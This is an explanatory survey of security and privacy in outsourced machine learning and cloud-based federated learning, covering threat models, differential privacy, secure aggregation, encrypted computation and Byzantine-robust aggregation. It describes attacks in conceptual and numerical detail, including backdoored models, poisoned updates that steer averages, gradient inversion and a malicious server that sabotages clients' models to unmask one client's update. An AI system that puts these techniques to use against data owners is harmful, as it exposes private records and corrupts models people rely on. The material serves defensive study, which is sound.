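# The security of federated learning in the cloud and of outsourced machine learning

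## Who sees what when machine learning runs in the cloud

Outsourced machine learning means training or running a model on somebody else's computers. Usually a customer, such as a hospital or a bank, rents machines from a cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its parameters, and training adjusts them until the program does well on a body of examples. In federated learning, the examples stay with the participants, called clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change in the parameters, called an update, to a server that combines the updates into one model. That server usually runs in a cloud too.

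Federated learning in the cloud and outsourced machine learning both hand part of the work to a party that the data's owner does not control. Someone may then learn about the training data (data exposure), copy the model without permission (model theft), or corrupt the data or the training so that the model fails or misbehaves (poisoning). Evasion, in which an attacker crafts an input to fool a trained model, threatens models wherever they run.

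### The outsourced pipeline

A hospital that wants a model to predict which patients will need readmission, but lacks the machines to train it, might start by copying patient records into a cloud provider's storage. According to *Toward Confidential Cloud Computing*, by Russinovich, Costa and colleagues, the provider normally encrypts data on its disks and network with keys tied to each customer, so an intruder who gets into the data centre can't read the data without the keys. But the provider often manages those keys. Sharma and Chen (2021) conclude in *Confidential machine learning on untrusted platforms* that customers have no verifiable way to keep a provider out of their data, and that using a public cloud often means trusting the provider completely. Google's cloud lets customers leave their keys with an outside company, which protects data in storage but not data in use.

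Someone with access to the storage could also change the records. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the NSA, CISA, FBI and their partners abroad tell data owners to guard against tampering by insiders and network intruders from the moment data arrives, and to use cryptographic hashes and digital signatures to detect later alterations. They also warn that third parties may have corrupted data before it is bought or scraped from them. The provider's other customers should have no access to the records unless the hospital grants it by mistake or loses a password. Microsoft makes customers responsible for their data, accounts and access management under every type of service it sells.

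Ordinary encryption doesn't protect data during training, because a processor normally has to decrypt data to compute on it. The records and the half-trained model therefore sit in memory in readable form. Several customers' virtual machines may share one physical computer, and a program called the hypervisor keeps them apart. In mainstream designs, according to Russinovich and colleagues, the hypervisor has full access to the memory of every machine it manages. Whoever controls it can read the patient records, copy the model or alter either one. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says its Nitro system gives its operators no way to get into a customer's machine, but this is the company's description of its own product. Russinovich and colleagues, who work for its competitor Microsoft, liken Amazon's Nitro Enclaves to designs in which the customer still has to trust the hypervisor.

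Another customer on the same computer can see far less. The hypervisor should prevent them from seeing anything directly, so they would have to rely on side channels, which leak information through timing, power use or shared processor caches. The processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown are well-known examples. Providers can often assign a graphics processor or other accelerator to one customer at a time, which removes much of the opportunity for such leaks.

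A dishonest trainer could also plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, points out in its taxonomy of attacks that control of the training code is enough to do this, and it mentions outsourced training as a particular opportunity. The readmission model could score every normal patient correctly and still return "low risk" whenever a record contained some odd combination of codes, so the hospital would struggle to notice the backdoor.

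Instead of training from scratch, the hospital can download a pretrained model from a public hub such as Hugging Face and continue training it on its own records. The model's author is a stranger who may have poisoned it. Loading the file may also run code that came with it on the hospital's rented machine, where the records are. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq and Romel, 2026) examined five sharing platforms and found widespread reliance on unsafe defaults, uneven enforcement of security rules, and confusion among developers about what running such code implies.

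It is harder to say how common hostile models are. By April 2025, the security company Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions and flagged 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, according to a Hugging Face report cited in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025). The same paper cites researchers who monitored Hugging Face for three months and identified 91 malicious models. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) gives a similar number, more than 100, for early 2024. A scanner's warning does not prove that a model is malicious, so the number of flagged models is a poor estimate of the number of attacks. That survey advises checking a model's signature or checksum and testing the model in isolation before using it. The isolated test matters more, because a matching checksum proves only that the file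 is the one its author published, and the author may be the attacker.

After training, the hospital puts its model on a hosted machine that answers requests. Without special protection, the provider can read the trained parameters and every query, including new patients' details. It could also edit or replace the model. Microsoft accepts responsibility for securing the infrastructure and the model hosting, while customers are responsible for their data and for how people use the model. The exact split depends on the service. A customer that buys a finished application takes on the least responsibility, and Microsoft recommends building custom models only to organisations with deep expertise.

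The last component is the prediction interface, where clinics send a record and get back a score. Outside users cannot see the parameters or the training data through it, but they can query the model, and in NIST's taxonomy query access is enough for several attacks. One is membership inference, which means determining whether a given record was in the training data. Another is model extraction, which means copying a model by querying it and learning from the answers. Encryption during training does not prevent either attack, because both use the model's answers. Queries do not change the model, but if the hospital later retrains it on users' inputs or corrections, those users could poison it.

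### Why federated learning still needs a server

Federated learning removes the first step of this pipeline, since nobody uploads the records. McMahan, Moore and colleagues proposed it at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) for phones, whose photos and typed text would be valuable for training but are often too private to collect. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) broadened the definition to include organisations. Under this definition, several clients solve a learning problem coordinated by a central server. They keep their raw data and send "focused updates intended for immediate aggregation".

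To coordinate training, the server chooses which clients take part, sends them the current model, drops those that reply too slowly and combines the replies from the rest. Researchers have also designed peer-to-peer schemes, in which clients exchange models directly with their neighbours instead. Avent and colleagues observe that these schemes still leave open who picks the model and its settings, and who finds the fault when something breaks, so they tend to end up placing some trust in a central authority. The privacy methods that work best with a server are also poorly suited to peer-to-peer schemes. Each client can add random noise to its own contribution, but this often makes the model much less accurate.

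The server receives less than the raw data, but McMahan and colleagues wrote in the original paper that clients must still place some trust in it. They gave the example of a model that represents text only by which words occur in it. The non-zero entries in a client's gradient, the vector that specifies how to change each parameter to reduce the error, then reveal exactly which words the phone's owner typed. Larger and denser models are harder to attack, especially when the attacker sees only the sum of many gradients, but McMahan and colleagues did not rule out attacks even then.

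### Federated averaging

The usual method is federated averaging, or FedAvg. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, a survey of more than 200 papers, call it the most employed aggregation algorithm. It works like this:

1. The server sets starting parameters $w_0$.
2. In round $t$ it picks a random fraction $C$ of the clients and sends them the current parameters $w_t$.
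3. Each chosen client $k$ copies $w_t$ and trains the copy on its own $n_k$ examples. It splits them into batches of size $B$ and, for each batch $b$, takes a small step that reduces the error: $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$. Here $\ell$ measures the error, $\nabla \ell$ is its gradient and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The client goes through all its data $E$ times and ends with parameters $w^k$.
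4. The client sends its update, $\Delta_k = w^k - w_t$.
5. The server averages the updates, giving each client a weight equal to its share of the examples, and adds the result to the model:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

where $n$ is the number of examples held by all the clients in the round. The server then starts the next round from $w_{t+1}$.

McMahan and colleagues have the clients send the retrained parameters themselves, while *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) has them send the differences described above. Both versions produce the same model when the server adds the full average difference to its current model, because the averaging weights sum to one.

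Suppose three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, and for one particular parameter they send +0.2, −0.1 and +0.4. Their weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so the server computes

$$0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times (-0.1) + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.02 - 0.03 + 0.24 = 0.23$$

and a parameter that stood at 1.00 moves to 1.23. An unweighted average would have moved it by about 0.17. The server repeats this for every parameter, of which there were 1,663,370 in one of the small digit-recognition networks that McMahan and colleagues tested.

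This sum has two weaknesses. The server needs only the total but receives the three numbers separately, so it can study each one. The formula also does not check what clients send. If the smallest client, which holds only a tenth of the data, reports +20 instead of +0.2, the average jumps from 0.23 to 2.21.

McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of networks on separate sets of 600 handwritten digits and averaged each pair. The averaged network had a lower error on the full training set than either original network when the two had started from the same random parameters, but it performed badly when they had started from different ones. FedAvg gives every client the same starting point in each round. Because clients do more training locally between rounds, FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than a baseline in which clients sent one gradient per round.

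### Cross-device and cross-silo

Federated learning has two main forms, and they differ enough that a security result for one may not apply to the other. Cross-device learning runs on phones and other small devices. Avent and colleagues put the typical population between a million and ten billion devices, with 50 to 5,000 taking part in each round. They put the typical length of training at 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. At least 5% of the devices in a round tend to drop out. Most devices take part in a given task only once, and the server does not address them by an identifier, so it can hardly build a record of each one's behavior.

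Cross-silo learning joins organisations such as hospitals or banks, typically between 2 and 100 of them. They are nearly always online, the server knows who they are, and usually all of them take part in every round. (Two organisations may also hold different facts about the same people, as a bank and a shop in one town might. They then exchange intermediate results of the computation, and FedAvg as written above does not apply.)

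An attacker's influence depends on the number of participants. One corrupt hospital among ten equal partners supplies a tenth of the updates in every round. If an attacker hijacks a hundred phones out of a million, and each round uses a thousand chosen at random, a hijacked phone would be picked once every ten rounds on average. But ten hospitals can sign contracts and sue each other, which a million anonymous phone users cannot do.

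The best-known production systems are cross-device. In *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people with experience of cross-silo federated learning and found that its adoption was still limited. The obstacles included a lack of trust between the participating organisations and difficulty working out what privacy law requires of them.

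### Attackers and their methods

Security researchers describe a party by what it is willing to do. An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol and tries to learn what it can from what it sees. A malicious party may do anything, including sending false messages or running different code. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024), written by people who work on Google's own systems, describes an honest-but-curious server as one where the attacker cannot deploy new code but may store and analyse everything the server receives.

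Many guarantees hold only against an honest-but-curious server. Sharma and Chen report that most research on confidential training assumes this kind of server, and often also assumes that two companies sharing the work will not collude. All of this research assumes that the data and the model stay intact during training, so it does not address poisoning. Users cannot easily tell which kind of server they are using. Daly and colleagues concede that current federated systems offer little means of verifying what the server does.

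Clients can also be attackers. Each client in a round receives the current model, so a curious one can copy it and search it for traces of other people's data, and a malicious one can poison it. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts training examples and lets training run normally. In model poisoning, which Khan and colleagues consider stronger, the attacker alters the update itself. Untargeted poisoning lowers accuracy on all inputs, whereas targeted poisoning affects chosen ones. A backdoor is a targeted attack activated by a trigger. Khan and colleagues rate targeted attacks as much weaker because they affect fewer inputs. That ranking is debatable from the victim's side, because a backdoor may never be detected, while the first routine test would reveal a general loss of accuracy.

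A server that wants the data can use gradient inversion, which rebuilds training examples from an update. How well any of these attacks works depends partly on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, while a black-box attacker can only send queries. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. NIST wants defences tested against strong adaptive attacks because researchers have often published protections that a better attack then broke.

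### Families of defence

Some defences hide the data from whoever does the computing. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data without decrypting it, but the computation is much slower. Multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Secure aggregation does this just for adding up updates. In the worked round, each client would multiply its update by its number of examples, and the server would learn only the total, 230, which it would divide by 1,000 to get 0.23.

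A trusted execution environment uses the processor to isolate and encrypt a computation so that the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter it. The hardware also provides attestation, a signed statement identifying the code it is running. The customer still has to verify that this code does what it should.

Differential privacy limits what the results reveal by adding random noise, so that one person's data can change the outcome only slightly. The parameter ε (with a small slack, δ) limits the size of that change, and smaller values mean more privacy. Because the protection is in the model, it still applies when strangers query the trained model.

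The server can defend against poisoning by replacing the plain average with robust aggregation, a rule that limits the influence of a minority of bad updates. Many such rules compare individual updates with one another, but secure aggregation hides those updates from the server.

With only ordinary encryption and isolation in place, these parties are in a position to mount each threat:

| Stage | Data exposure | Model theft | Poisoning |
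|---|---|---|---|
| Stored data | Provider, if it holds the keys; anyone with the customer's credentials | No model yet | Third-party data suppliers; insiders and intruders with write access |
| Training on rented machines | Provider; other customers, through side channels | Provider; other customers, through side channels | Provider, through the data, the code or the parameters |
| Downloaded pretrained model | The model's author, if loading the file runs hidden code | The model's author, by the same route | The model's author, or anyone who can replace the file |
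| Hosting | Provider, which can read queries; other customers, through side channels | Provider; other customers, through side channels | Provider, by altering the parameters |
| Prediction interface | Outside users, for example through membership inference | Outside users, through model extraction | Outside users, only if their inputs enter later training |
| Federated round | Server, from the updates; clients, from the shared model | Server and clients, which all hold the model | Clients, through their data or updates; a malicious server |

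## What can be proved about keeping data private

Differential privacy, secure aggregation and encrypted computation are three of the defences against data exposure that come with mathematical proofs. A proof rules out every attack that fits its assumptions, including attacks nobody has invented yet, which no experiment can do. Only the proofs for differential privacy cover the finished model, since those for the other two defences cover only the inputs.

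### Differential privacy

Imagine that a hospital trains its readmission model twice, once with a particular patient's record and once without. Training involves random choices, so each dataset could produce many different models, some likelier than others. Differential privacy requires the probabilities to be nearly the same in both cases. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use the standard definition. A randomised procedure $M$ is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets $d$ and $d'$ that differ in one record, and for any set $S$ of possible outputs,

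$$\Pr[M(d) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(d') \in S] + \delta$$

If we ignore δ, the patient's record can make an outcome at most 1.11 times as likely at ε = 0.1, 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1, and 2,981 times as likely at ε = 8.

The slack δ is roughly the probability that this limit fails. Abadi and colleagues prefer δ to be smaller than 1/$N$, where $N$ is the number of records, because a program that picked one record at random and published it in full would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/$N$.

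The limit holds whatever else the attacker knows. Abadi and colleagues allow for an attacker who knows the training procedure, reads the finished parameters and even controls all the other records. But the limit covers only what a person's own record adds to the attacker's knowledge. If the model shows that smokers return to hospital more often, an insurer learns something about every smoker, including those whose records were not used in training.

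### Clipping, noise and accounting

In ordinary training one strange record can move the model by any amount, so no fixed quantity of noise would be sure to hide it. Abadi and colleagues therefore cap each record's influence and add noise in proportion to the cap. Their method, usually called DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), repeats these steps:

1. Pick each record independently with a small probability $q$.
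2. Compute a separate gradient for each picked record.
3. Clip the gradients. Any gradient longer than a threshold $C$ shrinks to length $C$. With $C = 1$, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
4. Add up the clipped gradients and add bell-curve (Gaussian) noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every entry. Divide by the expected number of picked records and change the model accordingly.
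5. Add the step's privacy cost to a running total.

The running total is needed because every step leaks a little more. Abadi and colleagues proved that $T$ steps satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy, for ε below a certain size, if

$$\sigma \ge c\,\frac{q\sqrt{T \log(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

where $c$ is a constant. Four times as many steps therefore need twice the noise for the same ε. They also gave a better way to calculate the total. For a run of 10,000 steps with $q$ = 1%, σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001, the best earlier method gave ε ≈ 9.34 and theirs gave 1.26.

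Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019) stress in *That which we call private* that ε is only an upper bound on leakage. For one of their models, the simplest accounting gave an ε of 8,421 and a more refined method gave 10, although the training and the leakage were the same in both calculations. They then attacked the model and worked out from the attack's modest success that the true value had to be at least 0.04. The true value could therefore be anywhere from 0.04 to 10, though the lower bound is probably too low because the attack was simple.

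The proof also covers a slightly different procedure from the one used in practice. It assumes that every record is picked independently at each step, but Abadi and colleagues note that programmers usually shuffle the records and divide them into groups.

### Protecting a record or a whole client

The guarantee of differential privacy depends on what counts as one record. On a phone, each typed word can be a training example, and one owner may contribute thousands. Hiding any single example would do little to protect a password that the owner typed fifty times. When δ is zero, a bound of ε for one example becomes a bound of 50ε for a person with fifty examples.

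*Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017) defines differential privacy by comparing datasets that differ in everything one user contributed. It adapts federated averaging by clipping each client's whole update and adding noise to the average. *DP-LAC* (2026) says this method, DP-FedAvg, is still the standard one for federated learning.

They tested it on a model that predicts the next word, using public data from 763,430 users. Without privacy protection, the model reached 17.5% accuracy with 100 users per round. With a privacy guarantee of ε = 4.6 and δ = 10⁻⁹, it was just as accurate, but training needed about 5,000 users per round and roughly 60 times as much computation. With 100 million users to draw from, the same training would have had an ε of 1.2.

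Having many clients helps because each one takes part less often and the noise has to hide only one client among many. Ten hospitals that all join every round get neither benefit. With the same clipping threshold and the same amount of noise in the sum, the noise in their average would be 500 times as large as in an average over 5,000 phones. Hospitals would therefore do better to protect individual patients rather than whole hospitals, although this leaves facts about a hospital exposed, such as whether it treats a rare disease. A patient with records at several hospitals also gets weaker protection than the stated ε.

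The guarantee also depends on who adds the noise. In DP-FedAvg the server does, so the guarantee holds against people who see the model but not against the server, which receives each update before adding noise. *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022) points out that clients therefore have to trust the server. Alternatively, each client can add enough noise to protect its own update, which is known as local differential privacy. *On Using Secure Aggregation in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2024) describes this as robust and requiring few assumptions, but generally worse for accuracy. If noise of standard deviation $s$ is enough to hide one client, and 10,000 clients each add that much independently, the noise in their sum has standard deviation $100s$, because it grows with the square root of the number of clients, whereas a trusted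 server would add noise of only $s$ to the sum.

### The limit on membership inference

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let $d$ be the dataset with the patient's record and $d'$ the one without it, and let $S$ be all the models for which the attacker would answer "this patient was in the data". When the patient really was in the data, the attacker gives that answer with probability $\Pr[M(d) \in S]$, which is the true-positive rate. When the patient was not, the probability is $\Pr[M(d') \in S]$, the false-positive rate. Substituting these into the definition gives

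$$\text{true-positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false-positive rate} + \delta$$

which Erlingsson and colleagues state as a proposition, crediting earlier work by Hall, Rinaldo and Wasserman.

Suppose the attacker tolerates 1% false positives and δ is close to zero. At ε = 1, the attacker can detect at most 2.7% of the members. Among 1,000 patients in the data and 1,000 outside it, the attacker would correctly name at most about 27 and wrongly name 10. The limit rises to 7.4% at ε = 2 and 55% at ε = 4. At ε = 8 the formula gives 2,981%, which sets no limit because it is above 100%. Applying the definition with the two datasets swapped lowers the limit to 99.97%, so the attacker could still detect almost every member.

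A model trained at ε = 8 may be harder to attack than that number suggests. Many different procedures share the same ε and δ, and the bound has to cover the worst of them. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) examined a DP-SGD run with ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001. Judging by those two numbers alone, an attacker with a 10% false positive rate could detect up to 99.95% of members. A full analysis of the noise in that run lowered the limit to 61%. At a 1% false positive rate, the formula the paper fitted to the run gives a limit of about 22%.

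Comparing two values of ε can mislead when their δ values differ. Gomez and colleagues show that a procedure with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. They want researchers to report a different single number, from which a reader can calculate the limit at any false-positive rate. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026) adds that whoever reports the result can choose δ to make ε look smaller, and that a single (ε, δ) pair with δ above zero cannot rule out a catastrophic failure.

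Developers accept large values of ε because small ones reduce accuracy. In results that Gomez and colleagues reproduce, an image classifier trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, classified 56.8% of images correctly at ε = 1 and 81.4% at ε = 8. Starting from a model already trained on other photographs raised these figures to 94.7% and 96.7%, but the privacy guarantee then does not cover those other photographs. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, warns that DP-SGD can also amplify existing biases.

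### Secure aggregation

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes a secure aggregation protocol designed at Google. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one client adds to its value and the other subtracts from its own.

Suppose three clients hold 3, 5 and 9. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 4, clients 1 and 3 share 7, and clients 2 and 3 share 2:

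| Client | Value | Masks | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +4 +7 | 14 |
| 2 | 5 | −4 +2 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | −7 −2 | 0 |
| Sum | 17 | 0 | 17 |

The masks cancel, so the server gets the right total. It cannot work out the individual values, because 10, 6 and 1 with masks of 4, 0 and 1 would have produced the same messages. In the real protocol, the numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock, and the masks are spread evenly over the whole range. Every set of values with the right total then fits the messages equally well.

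An update may have millions of entries, and agreeing on a random number for each would take too much communication. Each pair of clients therefore agrees only on a short seed, which both expand into the same list of masks. They get the seed through a Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets them derive a shared secret even though the server carries and reads their messages.

Phones often drop out. If client 3 disappears after agreeing on its masks, the server holds 14 and 3. These also add up to 17, but only 8 of that is data. The other 9 comes from the leftover masks, 7 and 2. To prepare for this, every client splits its secret key into shares and gives one to each of the others. Any $t$ shares can rebuild the key, but fewer reveal nothing about it. The surviving clients send the server their shares of client 3's key, which it uses to calculate the leftover masks and subtract them.

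This repair creates a new danger, because client 3 may just have been slow. If its message arrives late, the server can remove its masks and read the value. So each client also adds a private mask of its own and gives out shares of that mask too. For each client, the others reveal only one set of shares, either those that remove its pairwise masks if it dropped out or those that remove its private mask if it stayed.

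Bonawitz and colleagues proved that an honest-but-curious server learns only the sum of the clients' values. If it pools its knowledge with fewer than $t$ clients, the group learns only its own members' values and the sum of the rest. The proof assumes that the encryption and the mask generator are secure, and that no efficient program can distinguish a Diffie-Hellman secret from a random number, which a large quantum computer could do.

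The protocol has fairly low overhead. When 1,024 clients each submitted about a million entries, they sent 1.73 times as much data as they would have without protection. But each client's work grows with the number of participants. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* presents a successor whose overhead grows much more slowly, assuming the attacker controls no more than a set fraction of the clients.

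### What the sum reveals

The proof does not cover what the sum itself reveals. If clients 1 and 2 tell the server their values, 3 and 5, it can subtract them from the sum of 17 to get client 3's value, 9. An exact sum is never differentially private, because an attacker who knows every other value sees 17 if client 3 holds 9 and 16 if it holds 8. The two cases never produce the same output, so no finite ε satisfies the definition unless δ is 1. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that if a text model records which words occur, the server can still learn that somebody in the round typed a particular word, though not who.

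*How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* measures the average leakage through the sum of clients' updates, which shrinks as more clients take part if their data are similar. *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (2024) argues, however, that an average guarantees nothing in the worst case, which could well be that of a client whose data are unlike everyone else's.

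Secure aggregation and differential privacy can make up for each other's weaknesses. *Lotto* (2024) describes a scheme in which each client adds an even share of the noise before masking its update. With 10,000 clients, each adds noise with a standard deviation of only $s/100$, and the noise in the sum has the standard deviation $s$ that a trusted server would have used. This avoids most of the accuracy loss of local differential privacy. But each update carries very little noise, so its privacy depends on the masks. The sum also has too little noise if clients drop out, or if clients working for the server leave out their share.

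### When the server cheats

A malicious server can invent clients. If it runs clients 1 and 2 in the example itself, it knows the masks 7 and 2. It receives 0 from client 3 and adds 9 to recover that client's value.

Bonawitz and colleagues designed a stronger version of their protocol to stop this. Clients register their keys on a public list that the server cannot forge, and they sign their messages. They also confirm to one another who has dropped out, so the server cannot collect both kinds of share by telling different clients different things. This version is secure against a server that sends false messages, provided fewer than a third of the clients collude with the server.

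A registry can prove that a key is registered, but not that an honest person holds it, and the server usually chooses who takes part. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) proposes running the aggregation inside protected hardware and having clients audit the server's records. By its own analysis, a server might select only corrupted clients, and then the auditors would be corrupt too.

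Another attack works without invented clients and without breaking the cryptography. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, noticed that the security proofs treat clients' inputs as fixed, whereas in federated learning each update depends on the model the server sends. In their attack, the server sends the real model to one target and a sabotaged model to everyone else.

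The sabotage uses a common component of neural networks, the ReLU function, which outputs zero whenever its input is zero or negative. The server sets the parameters so that the input can never be positive. The output then stays at zero whatever data a client trains on, so training changes nothing and the client's update is zero. If clients 1 and 2 receive such a model, the secure sum is 0 + 0 + 9, and the server can read client 3's update in full. This works with any number of other clients. The server can then try to rebuild client 3's training examples from the update, as it could without secure aggregation.

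Those other clients could easily notice that their updates were all zeros and refuse to continue, so Pasquini and colleagues built a version that is harder to notice because it tampers with only two parameters. The server trains the target's model so that those parameters change only if a particular record is in the target's data, and it blocks any change to them in everyone else's model. In tests on three sets of images, the server could tell whether the target held a chosen picture with about 99% accuracy when clients trained on up to 128 images at a time, and with at least 96% accuracy in every setting tested.

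Pasquini and colleagues suggest that clients compare hashes of the models they received and stop if the hashes differ. This blocks the attack on a chosen client, but a server could still send the same tampered model to everyone and learn whether anybody in the round holds the record.

Noise from the clients also helps against a sabotaged model. Honest clients add their share after training, so they add it even when the model has reduced their update to zero. The server therefore receives the target's update with the full amount of noise, and clipping limits the update's size whatever model the server sent. The registry is still necessary because invented clients would add no noise.

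### Encrypted computation

With homomorphic encryption, a hospital sends the provider encrypted records and gets back an encrypted model that only the holder of the key can decrypt. The usual guarantee is that no efficient attacker without the key can tell apart the encryptions of two datasets of the same size. This guarantee depends on the difficulty of a mathematical problem, which for most current schemes is solving large systems of equations with small errors mixed in.

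The privacy that encryption provides depends on who holds the key. In federated learning, clients can share one key so that the server can add up their encrypted updates, but a server that colludes with any one client can then decrypt every update. Splitting the key so that decryption requires several clients prevents this. Encryption alone doesn't prove that the provider did the right calculation. A malicious provider could train and return a different model unless the customer also requires a proof of correct computation.

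Multi-party computation divides the data among several computers instead. To hide the value 3, a hospital might send 61 to one company and 42 to another, with numbers wrapping around at 100. A second hospital could split 5 into 17 and 88. Each company adds the two numbers it holds, and their results, 78 and 30, add up to 108, or 8 after wrapping. Each company sees only random-looking numbers. Multiplication is harder because the companies have to exchange messages, but a model can be trained using enough additions and multiplications.

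The guarantee, as Pasquini and colleagues summarise it, is that nothing leaks about the inputs except what the output reveals. This fails if too many parties collude. In the example, the two companies could recover every value by combining what they hold. Some protocols stay private even if all parties but one collude, while others need an honest majority. Protocols designed for honest-but-curious parties give no guarantee if a party sends false messages, and those that withstand cheating require more resources to run.

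Neither technique limits what the finished model reveals. If encrypted training produces the same parameters as ordinary training, the same attacks on the model will work equally well. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) describes a joint analysis of immune cells from several institutions. Secure aggregation hides the intermediate messages but not the released result, so the paper tests that result for membership inference. To provably limit that leakage, the parties would have to add differential privacy noise inside the encrypted computation.

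| Method | Guarantee | Assumption | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy, noise from the server | The model reveals little about any one record or client | An honest server; correct clipping, sampling and noise | The server sees each update; a large ε limits little |
| Differential privacy, noise from each client alone | Each update reveals little, even to the server | The client's own software works correctly | Large loss of accuracy |
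| Secure aggregation, basic version | The server learns only the sum | An honest-but-curious server; fewer than $t$ colluding clients; sound cryptography | The sum can leak; the server can invent clients |
| Secure aggregation with signed messages | The same, even if the server sends false messages | A trustworthy key registry; fewer than a third of clients collude | The sum can leak; the server can send clients different models |
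| Secure aggregation with shared noise | The server sees only a noisy sum, which reveals little about any one client | As for secure aggregation, and enough clients add their noise | Dropouts and colluding clients weaken the protection |
| Homomorphic encryption | The provider learns nothing from the encrypted data | A hard mathematical problem; a safe key | No proof of correct computation; the decrypted model can leak |
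| Multi-party computation | The parties learn only the agreed output | Limited collusion; in many protocols, parties that follow the rules | The output can leak |

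## What can be proved about poisoned updates and dishonest trainers

Secure aggregation gives the server a correct sum even if one of the updates in it is malicious. As the worked round of federated averaging showed, one such update can badly distort a plain average. Now suppose five clients with equal amounts of data send updates for one parameter. Four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.05. The fifth sends 50, and the average jumps to 10.84. An attacker who knows the other values can choose the result exactly: sending −19.2 makes the average −3. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that this works against any weighted average in which every client has some weight. ("Byzantine" is computer scientists' word for a participant that may send anything at all.)

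### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

The coordinate-wise median sorts the clients' values for each parameter and takes the middle one, which is 1.1 here. The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of values at each end and averages the rest. Dropping one at each end leaves 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, whose average is also 1.1.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates and keeps only one. With $n$ clients, of which at most $f$ are bad, the server does the following:

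1. It measures the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. It gives each update a score, the sum of the distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours.
3. It applies the update with the lowest score and ignores the others.

With five clients and one attacker, each update's score is the sum of its squared distances to the two nearest other updates. The updates 1.0 and 1.1 both score 0.02, 0.9 and 1.2 both score 0.05, and 50 scores about 4,773. Krum breaks the tie by client number and picks 1.0. If the scores counted the distances to all the other updates, two attackers could work together to get a bad update picked. One would send a huge value to drag the average far away, and the other would send that average, which always has the smallest total squared distance to the rest.

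A cautious attacker sends 0.85 instead of 50. The median and the trimmed mean then both give 1.0, and Krum picks 0.9, all below the honest average of 1.05. The server has no good reason to reject 0.85, which is closer to 0.9 than 0.9 is to 1.0, so the attacker can do this again in every round.

When honest clients disagree a lot, the attacker can reverse the direction of training. In an example from *Fall of Empires* (2019), three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five values is −0.1, so the model moves the wrong way.

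### How many bad clients the rules tolerate

The theorems about these rules therefore bound the damage rather than rule it out. The original theorems assume that all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution, so their updates differ only by chance.

Blanchard and colleagues proved that training with Krum converges if $2f + 2 < n$, which allows three bad clients out of ten. The proof also requires the true gradient to be long compared with the random error in each client's estimate of it, about nine times as long in this example. Gradients shrink as training approaches a minimum, so this condition eventually fails unless clients use larger and larger batches. *Fall of Empires* proves that attackers can sometimes defeat Krum when the random error is too large. They all send the average of the honest updates, reversed and shrunk, and because the attackers' updates are identical,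 one of them can get the lowest score.

*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) adapts Krum to tolerate any number of bad clients below half. No rule can do better, because if half the clients were bad, the server could not tell which half was honest.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, asked how accurate a robust method can be. If each of the $n$ clients holds $m$ examples, then for some simple problems every method has an error of at least the order of

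$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

The first term is the attackers' contribution. The second is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as the total amount of data grows. With 1,000 clients, 10,000 examples each and 100 attackers, the terms are 0.001 and about 0.0003, ignoring constants. Giving each client more data reduces the first term, but recruiting more clients does not if a tenth of the new ones are also attackers.

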